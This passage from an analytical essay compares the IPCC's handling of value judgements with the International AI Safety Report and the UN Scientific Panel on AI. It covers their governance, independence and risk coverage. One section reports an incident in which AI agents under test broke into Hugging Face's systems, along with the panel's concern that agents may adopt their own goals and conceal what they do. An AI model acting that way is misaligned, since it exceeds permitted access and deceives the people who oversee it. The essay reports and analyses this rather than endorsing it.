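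People with little money cannot pay much to avoid a risk, so the method gives lower values to lives in poor countries. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that the chapter's values ranged from $1.5 million in the richest countries to $100,000 in poorer developing ones. On those figures, a $2 million flood defence that saves ten lives would be a bad investment in the poorer country, where they count as $1 million, and a good one in the richer country, where they count as $15 million.

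Kamal Nath, India's environment minister, had written to his colleagues around the world that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". When the working group met in Geneva in late July 1995, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the summary of the chapter. They wanted the same value for every human life, preferably the higher one. The economist David Pearce, one of the chapter's authors, refused to revise it and called the dispute a matter of "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He argued that a common value might be legitimate but was not what the IPCC had asked for. He also argued that there was no scientific basis for applying the highest value to everybody, and that averaging the values would hardly change the conclusions.

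He was right that no study could show every life to be worth $1.5 million, but nor could any study show that some lives are worth $100,000. Surveys can show what people on low incomes would pay to avoid a risk. The authors went further and treated that sum as the world's loss when those people die. His point about averages also depends on which average is used. In 2001 the IPCC quoted a world figure of about $1 million, ten times the lowest value in the 1995 chapter, and The Independent reported before the Geneva meeting that most of the deaths would occur in developing countries.

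The choice affected the advice governments would have taken from the report. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, claimed that the chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2% of the world's output, and the cost of preventing it at more than 2%. Governments would have concluded that doing little was cheaper. David Pearce denied this, saying that the chapter contained plenty to justify action and that the IPCC barred its authors from recommending policies. Meyer also pointed to an inconsistency unrelated to ethics. The valuations assumed that poor countries would stay poor, while the IPCC's work on emissions assumed that they would grow richer, which would presumably make them willing to pay more to save lives.

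The Indian magazine Down To Earth named R. K. Pachauri, who worked at an Indian research institute and later chaired the IPCC, among the economists under attack, so the dispute was not simply between rich-country economists and poor-country governments.

Under the IPCC's rules the summary had to reflect the chapter, so the delegates could not write in a different value, and the authors would not change theirs. The chapter stayed in the report, and the summary that governments approved acknowledged that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or how to add them up across countries. By the standards of the depoliticization critique this was a fairly good outcome, because readers of the summary could learn that there was a dispute and what it was about. By 2001 the IPCC was describing how analysts apply one average value to all countries, because many analysts find different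 values for different countries unacceptable in an international decision. It called the average "equity adjusted" and explained that it gives extra weight to what poorer people would pay. Using this average is still a value judgement, but the IPCC had now stated it openly, so readers could reject it.

### From a temperature limit to a pathway

The 1995 figures caused a row because they were easy to understand, but the value choices in the IPCC's later economic work are harder to find. Much of that work concerns emission pathways, which show how emissions could change over the century if the world is to stay within some limit. Researchers produce these pathways with integrated assessment models, computer models that link the economy, the energy system, land use and emissions.

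A modelling team starts with a storyline about how populations and incomes will grow. It adds assumptions about what each technology will cost and sets a limit, such as the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit. A program then searches across the world's regions and the decades to 2100 for the combination of measures that meets the limit at the lowest total cost or, in some models, with the highest total welfare. Many teams assume a single carbon price for the whole world, so that emissions cuts happen wherever they are cheapest. The resulting pathway gives figures for emissions, energy and land use in every region and decade.

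Looking for the cheapest solution already favors one goal over others, as Pachauri and colleagues acknowledge. The discount rate also affects which solution is cheapest. At 5%, spending $100 to remove carbon dioxide from the air in 75 years counts as a cost of $2.60 today, so the model tends to postpone expensive work. At low rates, it cuts emissions earlier and relies less on removing carbon dioxide later.

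In models that maximize welfare, an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so the optimal solution would move money from rich regions to poor ones until their incomes were about equal. To prevent this, modellers usually give each region a weight, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, that cancels the difference. Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025), in *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures*, a policy brief for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, object that these weights freeze income inequality at its existing level. A modeller could answer that no government expects transfers on that scale and that climate research is the wrong place to plan them. That may be a good reason, but it is a political one, and it is built into coefficients that hardly anyone outside the field will read.

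### How bioenergy with carbon capture entered the pathways

Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) is the best-documented case of a model assumption that became a political option. Many pathways in the 2018 report relied on it. Crops take carbon dioxide out of the air as they grow, so burning them and burying the carbon produces, on paper, both energy and negative emissions. *The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) traces how BECCS became part of the IPCC's scenarios.

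Until 2007 the IPCC worked mainly with its own scenarios, which described plausible social futures without any climate policy. In 2006 it decided to leave the next set to outside modelling teams, so that it would only assess scenarios. Under the new method, researchers would first choose how much extra energy greenhouse gases should be trapping in 2100, measured in watts per square metre, and then look for social and economic developments that would produce that amount.

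At an expert meeting in September 2007, participants disagreed about whether the lowest pathway should end at 2.9 or 2.6 watts per square metre. Only one team had ever produced a 2.6 pathway, and its members doubted it was feasible. Both pathways required demanding cuts in emissions, but to get from 2.9 to 2.6 the team had added a massive expansion of BECCS on large areas of land. Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others argued that leaving out 2.6 would be policy-prescriptive, because scientists and politicians would then never consider that future.

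The IPCC appointed a committee to check whether the 2.6 pathway was technically sound and whether others could reproduce it. Four modelling teams reproduced it, all giving BECCS a central role. The committee described the assumptions about technology and institutions as very challenging to achieve, but it found that the pathway met its criteria and recommended it. Nobody had yet tested BECCS at close to the necessary scale. Beck and Mahony observe that technical feasibility and reproducibility had replaced social plausibility as the test for scenarios. Four teams using similar models and the same technology showed that the calculation works, but they did not show that countries could find the land or that the people living on it would agree.

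### Do pathways make some futures look inevitable?

Beck and Mahony argue that such pathways have a "world-making" power. The 2.6 pathway seemed to show that the world could still keep warming below 2 °C. This allowed negotiators to adopt ambitious goals in Paris in 2015, and politicians came to regard BECCS as necessary for meeting them. Beck and Mahony had suggested in an earlier article, *The IPCC and the politics of anticipation* (2017), that such projections may come to function as regulatory science, which officials use to set and defend rules.

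The pathway also distributed burdens. If people in 2070 will remove carbon dioxide from the air, people today can emit more, and Beck and Mahony cite work pointing out that the largest emitters gain most from the delay. A model driven by a carbon price also has little room for changes in behaviour or social organization, which may be one reason the 2018 report's four pathways included no radical change of that kind. In *Imagining the corridor of climate mitigation*, Beck and Oomen (2021) add that the IPCC claimed to draw a map but became a "corridor maker" that narrowed the imaginable futures to those that modellers found technically feasible and cost-efficient.

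It is much easier to show that negotiators used the pathway than that they would have decided otherwise without it. Governments were already discussing 2 °C before 2007, as the German reviewer's comments on the burning embers diagram show. Beck and Mahony themselves say that the IPCC's work is not the only source of the controversy over BECCS. The models may also have been right that the temperature goals required carbon removal. Pachauri and colleagues write that, after further years of high emissions, researchers now widely regard rapid deployment of new removal technologies, together with steep near-term cuts, as necessary for the long-term goals. Readers who had never heard of BECCS could still blame the IPCC for hiding the fact that a reassuring curve relied on a gamble. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the IPCC's physical science group for the sixth assessment, said that the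 2014 report had not included negative emissions "in a fully transparent way". But Meinshausen and Hare also had a point, because settling on 2.9 watts would in effect have told governments that their most ambitious goal was not worth examining.

### Who uses the energy in 2050

In *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, published in the journal Climate Policy, a group of Indian researchers examined what the pathways imply for different parts of the world (Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman, 2024). In an earlier version with the same title, published with the Third World Network, an advocacy group, they advised developing countries not to use the IPCC's pathways as a benchmark in negotiations (Jayaraman, Kanitkar and Mythri, 2023).

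Modelling teams submitted 2,425 scenarios to the IPCC, which accepted 1,202 for its global assessment. Of these, 700 kept warming within the range of the Paris goals. To compare developed and developing countries, Kanitkar and colleagues analysed the 556 of those 700 that divide the world into ten regions.

An analysis of 556 IPCC scenarios found that today's inequalities in income, energy use and emissions continue in 2050 in all of them. The average North American in 2050 uses six to eight times as much energy as the average person in sub-Saharan Africa, and about five times as much as the average South Asian. These figures include renewable energy, so the limit on emissions cannot by itself explain the gap. In the scenarios that hold warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, 65 to 85% of the carbon dioxide captured or stored before the world reaches net zero is in developing countries.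 In the two families of models that supplied the most scenarios, sub-Saharan Africa, the poorest region, also cuts its emissions fastest between 2020 and 2030.

The claim about inequality depends somewhat on the measure used. Kanitkar and Jayaraman report that in the 1.5 °C scenarios, income per person rises from about $3,000 to $9,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and from about $55,000 to $72,000 in North America. The gap in dollars grows, but the ratio of North American to sub-Saharan African income falls from about 18 to 8. Pachauri and colleagues note that in the storyline most modellers use, income inequality falls about twice as fast as it has in recent years. Critics can fairly call the world in these scenarios unjust, but that does not make it more unequal than the one current trends would produce.

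Modellers also reply that their cost-effective pathways do not specify who should pay. *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments*, a 2022 article in Science, makes this point. If the cheapest place to build a solar plant is Kenya, Canada can still finance it. The distinction is sound, but much then depends on the financing. Pachauri and colleagues put the necessary transfers at between a few hundred billion dollars and trillions, and expect political resistance to them. Money would not solve every problem either. Kanitkar and Jayaraman report that the risk of hunger rises in the strictest scenarios because these scenarios use so much land to store carbon. They add that the models do not require solutions to ensure food security or end poverty.

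The IPCC also filtered the scenarios, accepting only those that came with a formal model and ran to 2100, among other criteria. These rules are reasonable for calculating the temperature at the end of the century, but they would exclude a scenario that shared out emissions fairly and stopped in 2050. Almost half of the 556 scenarios came from two models, one Austrian and one German, and the institute behind the Austrian model also ran the submission database. Kanitkar and Jayaraman see a possible conflict of interest in this, but present no evidence that the institute favoured its own work. Even if it did not, the concentration is a problem because any average of the scenarios will lean towards those two teams' modelling habits.

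One such average appeared in the summary for policymakers, which stated that emissions fall by 43% by 2030 in pathways that limit warming to 1.5 °C. This was the median of 97 scenarios, most of which lay between 34% and 60%. The summary also stated that most scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity, and a footnote added that the "IPCC is neutral with regard to the assumptions underlying the scenarios". Later that year, governments at the UN climate conference in Egypt wrote the 43% into their decision as the cut needed to meet the limit, without these qualifications. During the summary's approval, delegates from developing countries had asked for more detail on how the cuts would fall on different regions, but received little. Jayaraman and Kanitkar presented their objection at the UN talks in a poster, *No Equity in the IPCC AR6 Global Modelled Scenarios*.

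Their own alternative scenarios keep total carbon dioxide emissions the same but give developed countries steeper cuts and developing countries more time, which shows that the climate limit does not determine how the cuts are distributed. The scenarios provide little evidence about whether developed countries could cut that fast. Under a related calculation that divides the remaining emissions fairly, Germany would have to reach net zero by 2039, well before its official target, for an even chance of keeping warming below 1.7 °C.

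### The mapmaker's answer

Ottmar Edenhofer, who compares scientists to mapmakers, accepts much of this criticism. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) develop the comparison in *Cartography of pathways*. They reject the idea that politicians can set the goals and leave scientists to find value-free means, because even words such as "efficiency" and "risk" involve moral judgments. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, they argue that people can judge a goal only once they know what it would take to reach it.

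They illustrate this with bioenergy. Suppose a government wants to limit warming to 2 °C at the lowest cost, so it taxes carbon and subsidizes renewables. Energy companies respond by using a lot of bioenergy. Researchers then find that the new plantations cause emissions of their own and raise food prices. Food security becomes one of the goals, and the government may need to weigh its goals differently or even reconsider the 2 °C limit. In PIK's summary of the model, people should re-examine the goal as well as the means when a policy has strong adverse effects. Assessors should therefore work with the people affected to explore several pathways and all their side effects, and leave the weighing of the goals to fair democratic procedures.

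This answers a good part of the critique. A conscientious mapmaker would publish pathways for several discount rates and say which moral view goes with each. The 1995 report could have shown delegates the damage with one value of life and with several, so they could see how much the result depended on that choice. The critics are asking for something similar when they demand scenarios with fairer burdens or less BECCS.

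The answer is weaker on the question of who produces the pathways. Assessors can include only pathways that researchers have modelled, and Pachauri and colleagues report that most modelling groups are in Europe, North America and Japan. A ministry in Dhaka that wants a pathway built on its own priorities may find that nobody has produced one, or that it failed the vetting. The 2.6 watt decision shows a different difficulty. Meinshausen and Hare wanted the IPCC to include an additional pathway, as the mapmaker model recommends, but including it made that pathway look more feasible.

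The model also assumes that readers will study the whole map. The EU's scientific advisory board on climate change did so when advising on a 2040 target. According to Pachauri and colleagues, it judged a set of scenarios by their feasibility and their fairness to other countries, took Europe's large past emissions into account, and recommended a cut of 90 to 95% from 1990 levels, stricter than the median scenario. But the board's job is to recommend a target, and the IPCC's rules forbid it to do the same. The IPCC left the choice to governments, which took the median in Egypt.

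## Who writes the two AI assessments, and who controls them?

Governments do not approve the text of either AI assessment, so their delegates could not delete material from it as they deleted the income figures in Berlin. Governments have still influenced both assessments by choosing the subjects, nominating some of the experts and arranging most of the staff support, and they barred the UN Panel from studying military AI.

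### A report with a chair chosen by Britain

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, thirty nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most capable AI models, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government's web page for the first full edition. Britain then commissioned Bengio to produce the AI Safety Report and gave him a secretariat inside its AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

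Bengio's team times its main reports to the AI summits. It published an interim report in May 2024 for the summit in Seoul, the first full edition in January 2025 for Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. To keep up with the research, it also published two short updates, one on new capabilities in October 2025 and one on technical safeguards in November.

The British government credits the 2025 edition to 100 experts in different roles. A group of academics wrote the text with guidance from leading researchers. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, nominated representatives to an Expert Advisory Panel. If each sent one person, they would make up about a third of the 100. The secretariat also collected comments from civil society groups and companies. Bengio and the writers decided which comments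 to use, and Bengio, as chair, has final responsibility for the report.

The nominees therefore have much less power than IPCC delegates. They agreed the report's principles and procedures with Bengio, but a government that dislikes a sentence can only try to persuade him and his writers to change it. This makes the work faster, and readers know who is responsible for the result. It also makes the report depend heavily on Bengio's judgement, and on Britain's decision to pick him.

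The British government also claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Taken literally, this can't be right, since the same page praises the input of industry leaders and lists government nominees among the experts. It presumably means that nobody outside the writing team could insist on a change. That safeguard matters, but a company that comments on a draft can still influence it by persuading the writers.

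The report makes no policy recommendations. Its writers cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist for reducing them. The rule against recommendations constrains the writers less than it seems to, because readers tend to treat an expert list of techniques as complete.

The writers record dissent mainly by describing it. In the interim report, Bengio acknowledged that the contributors disagreed on several questions, small and large. The 2025 edition describes expert disagreement about the danger of losing control of AI systems. Some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and others think it is modestly probable but deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. The 2026 edition, whose writing Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led, also describes competing expert views. Readers can learn more about expert disagreement from these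 passages than from the 2007 sea-level range, but they cannot see which of the report's own contributors hold which view.

Britain promised to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home for the report. The UN Panel now exists alongside the report rather than serving as its home. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in the same month that Bengio's team published the report's second edition.

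### How governments designed the UN Panel

An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General proposed a UN scientific panel on AI. Governments endorsed the idea in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024, and then negotiated the details. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025.

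Under the resolution, forty members serve in their personal capacity for three years. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can issue thematic briefs on narrower subjects when they see a need. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that the same resolution created. Up to twice a year, the panel's co-chairs also update the Assembly and hear the views of member states.

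Governments disagreed about how large a role they should have in the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the negotiations in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The bloc wanted a greater part in nominating the experts and a limited channel through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance. Countries of the global North strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies.

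Making the panel independent from governments benefits some governments more than others. A country whose universities and companies produce much of the research on AI can give up its channel to the panel and still expect the members to read its work. A country with few AI researchers may have no other way to influence what the panel considers. The Northern governments also had a good argument for independence, because delegates have held up IPCC summaries in fights over the text. Either design would have given some countries an advantage, and the negotiators chose between them before any scientist joined the panel.

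They agreed that states could propose names but the Secretary-General would draw up the list. He had to give "due consideration" to the states' nominations, balance the list by region and sex, and choose at most two people with the same nationality or affiliation. UN employees could not serve. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied during an open call in the autumn of 2025. Inquirer Plus reports that three UN bodies reviewed the applicants: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

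The UN General Assembly appointed the forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, over the objection of the United States, which complained among other things that the selection was not transparent. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 (Minkara 2026). The nineteen women and twenty-one men come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They have backgrounds in academia, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Panel Members*).

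States were already telling the panel what to prioritize on the day they appointed its members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that China urged the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue". Iran wanted the panel to listen to developing countries. Ukraine supported the panel but worried that an expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest.

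The negotiators left the panel's working procedures out of the resolution. In the IPCC, an assembly of all member governments decides how authors prepare reports, how to handle conflicts of interest and how to settle disputes. Oweke explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must therefore both write and administer the rules. He thinks this is a lot to ask of forty people who meet mostly online, most of whom don't know how the UN works.

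### The exclusion of military AI

Governments firmly limited the panel to non-military AI, and they broadened that limit over successive drafts of the resolution. In the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. The third revision stated that the resolution itself focused on non-military AI and did not cover military development or use. The fourth, dated 17 July 2025, extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the General Assembly kept that wording.

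The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cannot extend its mandate to military uses of AI. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) quotes the resolution and explains that the panel therefore did not address military applications or autonomous weapons. The report also treats military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside the mandate. The panel may thus discuss whether AI could help a criminal group make a pathogen, but not whether it could help an army do so. Some capabilities have both civilian and military uses. A model that finds software flaws is useful to a bank's security team and to a military unit that attacks banks, but the panel may study only the civilian use.

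A critic looking for depoliticization would give the panel some credit for stating that weapons were excluded and explaining who excluded them. However, the explanation appears near the end of the report, and the executive summary does not mention the exclusion. A minister who reads only the summary learns about loss of control, fraud and unequal access to AI, and may not notice that weapons are missing.

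### The first report and the first brief

The members met for the first time on 3 March 2026. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The rules require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel held a three-day meeting in person and more than sixty meetings online. It published its report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue was due to open in Geneva. It called the report preliminary and described it as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts. The IPCC, by comparison, takes six or seven years over each assessment cycle.

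In the opening pages, the panel describes itself as operating under a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". Governments negotiated this mandate, arguing over their own influence and taking weapons off the agenda. Brown distinguishes between things that are political and politics as an activity. By that distinction, the mandate is political in its origins, but the panel can still avoid politics in how it works, for example by refusing to weigh findings according to whom they please. That is probably all the phrase means, but a reader who doesn't know about the negotiations could easily take it to mean that politics had no part in deciding what the panel would study.

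In the same pages, the panel writes that the report represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", probably meaning "unanimous". This disclaimer is honest about the limits of the agreement, but it applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't show which passages members disputed or how many objected.

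The panel does better with uncertainty. It lists questions it cannot yet answer confidently, including how AI affects jobs and how dangerous AI-assisted biological attacks really are. It also explains that forecasts of economy-wide productivity diverge because economists make different assumptions about how quickly companies will adopt AI and what new tasks will appear. But the panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and listing these gaps in the research does not show where its own members disagree about research that already exists.

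The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has issued one more assessment since July, a thematic brief published on 21 September. It covers the summer's best-known AI incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. According to the panel, the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable systems. It does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

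The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Oweke had already pointed out that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Secretary-General Guterres issued a strong statement of support the same day and invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it further. Publishing quickly was useful because governments were discussing the incident that week, but it also meant that outside experts would comment after the press had covered the brief.

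That day's events also hinted at differences that the disclaimer hides. At an event in New York, Agence France-Presse asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joelle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Bengio told the audience that scientists need to separate what they know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. Barral and Bengio may well agree about the Hugging Face incident, since Barral was talking about rhetoric, not the brief. But the panel wrote in a press release that day that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and readers cannot tell how many of the forty members would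 have chosen the word "unravelling".

### How they compare with the IPCC

The table shows who controls what. The IPCC entry on interests relies on a comparison in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026).

| | IPCC | AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | Committees elected by governments, mostly from lists that governments and participating organizations supply | Britain commissioned the chair; countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate the advisory panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
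| Who sets the scope | Governments, after a meeting with scientists and other users | Governments set the subject at Bletchley; the chair and writers work out the contents | The General Assembly sets the subject and excludes military AI; the panel chooses topics within it |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary and as a whole for the chapters | The chair, who has final responsibility | The members, by "broad consensus" |
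| How dissent appears | Differing views in the chapters, confidence terms, meeting records and, rarely, minority reports | Descriptions of how experts disagree | A general disclaimer, with a list of evidence gaps |
| How experts disclose interests | Confidentially, with review by a standing committee | The report lists contributors' affiliations | To the UN, at nomination and during their terms; the panel has not published the declarations |

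The biggest difference is that no government has approved the Preliminary Report, so none could have removed a finding it disliked, as governments did in Berlin. But governments also do not have to stand by the report, as they are expected to stand by an IPCC summary. A government that dislikes something in it can reply that it never agreed to the report and that, under its disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of the United Nations.

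The two AI assessments are also less separate than the table suggests. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN Panel cites the 2026 AI Safety Report on what both call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late. It also cites the report's finding that current ways of governing AI are insufficient, and cites it again on the risks of open-source models. This is normal scholarly practice, and the AI Safety Report is an obvious source. Bengio is also only one of forty members, and his co-chair comes from another profession. But a diplomat who reads the same conclusion in both documents has weaker evidence than two independent assessments would provide, just as four similar models could not show that large-scale bioenergy was realistic.

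### Has the UN Panel shown that it is independent?

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden, published their critique a week after the Preliminary Report. They argue that the panel is valuable only if it is independent of both states and industry, and that it has not explained how it secures independence from either, though they do not accuse anybody of having captured it. They object that the panel asks the public to trust its members as scientists, whereas climate scientists had to earn trust through transparency.

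They write that it is unclear whether governments can filter the panel's findings or whether the panel sets its own agenda. The panel's documents partly resolve this. According to the FAQ and the September press release, the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The members have the status of UN experts on mission, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The panel also appears to have chosen the topic of its first brief freely. In July it had named the environment, child safety and the evaluation of governance instruments among its likely topics, but it wrote about the Hugging Face incident.

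Governments still have ways to influence the panel. The resolution lets the General Assembly decide whether to continue the panel's mandate at a review during its 82nd session, which starts in September 2027. The panel will present its next annual report in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, so members will finish it shortly before states make that decision. Members could see, even without instructions, that a chapter that angers several large countries might be risky. The panel has also announced that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", which is an odd offer if it wants to set its own agenda. A promise not to accept instructions cannot protect members whose governments control their universities' budgets or have harsher ways to pressure them.

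According to Oweke, four of the panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology companies, some of which are accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. A defender of the panel could answer that excluding these companies' staff would leave it worse informed, because much of what matters about advanced models is known only inside such companies. Even so, readers should be able to see where members work and what shares they own. The resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but it doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures.

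Tucker and colleagues show that practice varies elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, so the UN Panel's secrecy is not unusual among the bodies most like it. Unlike the IPCC, though, the Panel has not described a standing committee that checks declarations and could ask a member to step aside from a topic. Non-commercial interests matter too. Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit working on safer AI, and a sceptic might think this as relevant to his view of the risks as Barral's employer is to hers.

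The critique also covers the panel's funding. The General Assembly gave the panel no new budget, asked the Secretary-General to support it within existing resources, and encouraged states, companies, foundations and others to contribute. It wanted these contributions "made public in the interest of full transparency". In the Preliminary Report, the secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund set up with money from eBay's founder, and adds that the panel could not have done its work without them. Tucker and colleagues object that the report gives no amounts, does not separate money from in-kind help, and does not say whether the donors set conditions. Four panel members are nationals of the three donor countries. This is unremarkable in a panel with members from 37 countries, and nothing suggests a connection, but publishing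 the amounts and any conditions would have removed the doubt.

The critique itself is an example of how simple such disclosure can be. According to a note under the article, Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The editors of Tech Policy Press, which published the article, add that they too have received money from the Omidyar Network. Neither fact refutes the argument, and readers can quickly take both into account.

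Tucker and colleagues also want a clear barrier between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat. The outcome seems to differ from what governments wanted. Oweke writes that they were unwilling to leave the secretariat to the UN's digital office and wanted to involve more agencies, because UN bodies compete for mandates and donations and sometimes give self-serving advice. The digital office nonetheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO, and these three bodies also reviewed the candidates. The panel's one explicit safeguard against their influence is that three editors employed by the United Nations University report to the panel on the content and language of its texts, and to the university only on administrative matters. The report also lists nine rapporteurs from various UN agencies, but the note about the editors does not cover them.

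The panel's Preliminary Report describes existing forums for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists as partial and ad hoc, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting such talks continuously. That may be the experts' considered opinion, and there are decent arguments for it, since nearly every country belongs to the UN. But the UN created the panel, a UN office that works on digital policy runs its secretariat, and the panel is now suggesting a new task for the UN. Without a published record of how the sentence was drafted, outsiders cannot tell whether members or staff proposed it. The sentence also comes close to a recommendation, despite the rule against prescribing policy.

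Other points in the critique are weaker. Tucker and colleagues write that neither the report nor the panel's founding documents address independence from industry or states, which overlooks the disclosure duty, the limit of two members per affiliation and the promise to refuse instructions. They could argue more convincingly that these measures are thin and that outsiders can't check them. They also accuse the panel of warning about companies that assess their own systems while relying on evidence from those companies and their associates. One of their examples is an estimate of how quickly the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is increasing. The panel's reference list suggests that this estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models, rather than from a company assessing its own systems. Their criticism does apply to many benchmark scores, which developers often report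 themselves, and the panel could help readers by marking which figures come from developers.

Their most important question may be how the panel decided what to emphasize. They think it gives more attention to the most advanced models and catastrophic risks than to the harms and inequalities of AI systems already in use, and that this reflects the research interests of some of its most prominent members. Without doubting those members' integrity, they object that the panel has published no account of how it selected and ranked its topics, so readers cannot know whether a topic is prominent because the members judged it important or because of who the members are. In its executive summary, the panel says only that the report focuses on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, without explaining how the members decided which were pressing.

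## What do the AI assessments count as a risk, and what do they leave out?

The UN Panel has not explained how it chose its subjects, but readers can see its choices by comparing its Preliminary Report with the two full editions of the AI Safety Report. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use is deliberate harm, such as faking a relative's voice to get money. Malfunctions are unintended harms, such as false medical advice. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society, and job losses are the usual example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) keeps the categories but removes several subjects within them. The UN Panel instead arranges its findings by field, such as the economy, security and human rights.

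In the table, "section" means that a subject has its own heading in the contents list.

| Subject | AI Safety Report 2025 | AI Safety Report 2026 | Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Sections on fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons | Sections on the same four subjects | Spread over security, democracy and child safety; no military uses |
| Malfunction | Section on reliability | Section on reliability | False answers and the difficulty of testing systems |
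| Loss of control | Section | Section | Under AI agents and security |
| Labour | Section | Section | Under the economy |
| Human autonomy | No section | New section, which includes companion chatbots | Section, together with culture and child safety |
| Gap between countries in AI research | Section | No section | Sections on unequal inputs and on unequal influence |
| Market concentration | Section, together with "single points of failure" | No section | Section on the few actors that train leading models |
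| Environment | Section | No section | Under security, and again as an evidence gap |
| Privacy | Section | No section | Under human rights, mainly as surveillance |
| Copyright | Section | No section | Passing mentions |
| Discrimination | Section on bias | No section | Under human rights, and under languages and cultures |
| Annotation work | No section | A labour-intensive stage of development | A "bottleneck", and part of an evidence gap |
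| Ownership | No section | Income may shift to shareholders, under labour | Questions for further study |

All three documents cover criminals and other attackers, systems that fail or escape control, and lost jobs. They differ most over harms that can arise while companies build and sell AI much as they planned.

The assessments can also use the same heading for different risks. Under privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2025 covers models that leak personal details and people who use AI to infer sensitive facts about someone, though researchers had not found widespread violations of this kind. The UN Panel writes mostly about governments and businesses that use AI to monitor whole populations. Under market concentration, the main example in the 2025 report's summary is a technical failure. If banks and hospitals all rely on a few systems, one fault can disrupt all of them at once.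 A regulator could reduce that danger by making every bank keep a second supplier, but the same few companies would still decide how the systems behave. The UN Panel treats concentration as a matter of economic and political power.

### What the 2026 edition dropped

Six sections of the 2025 edition have no counterpart in the 2026 edition: bias, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The first report in the series, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), already listed market concentration, energy use, privacy and copyright.

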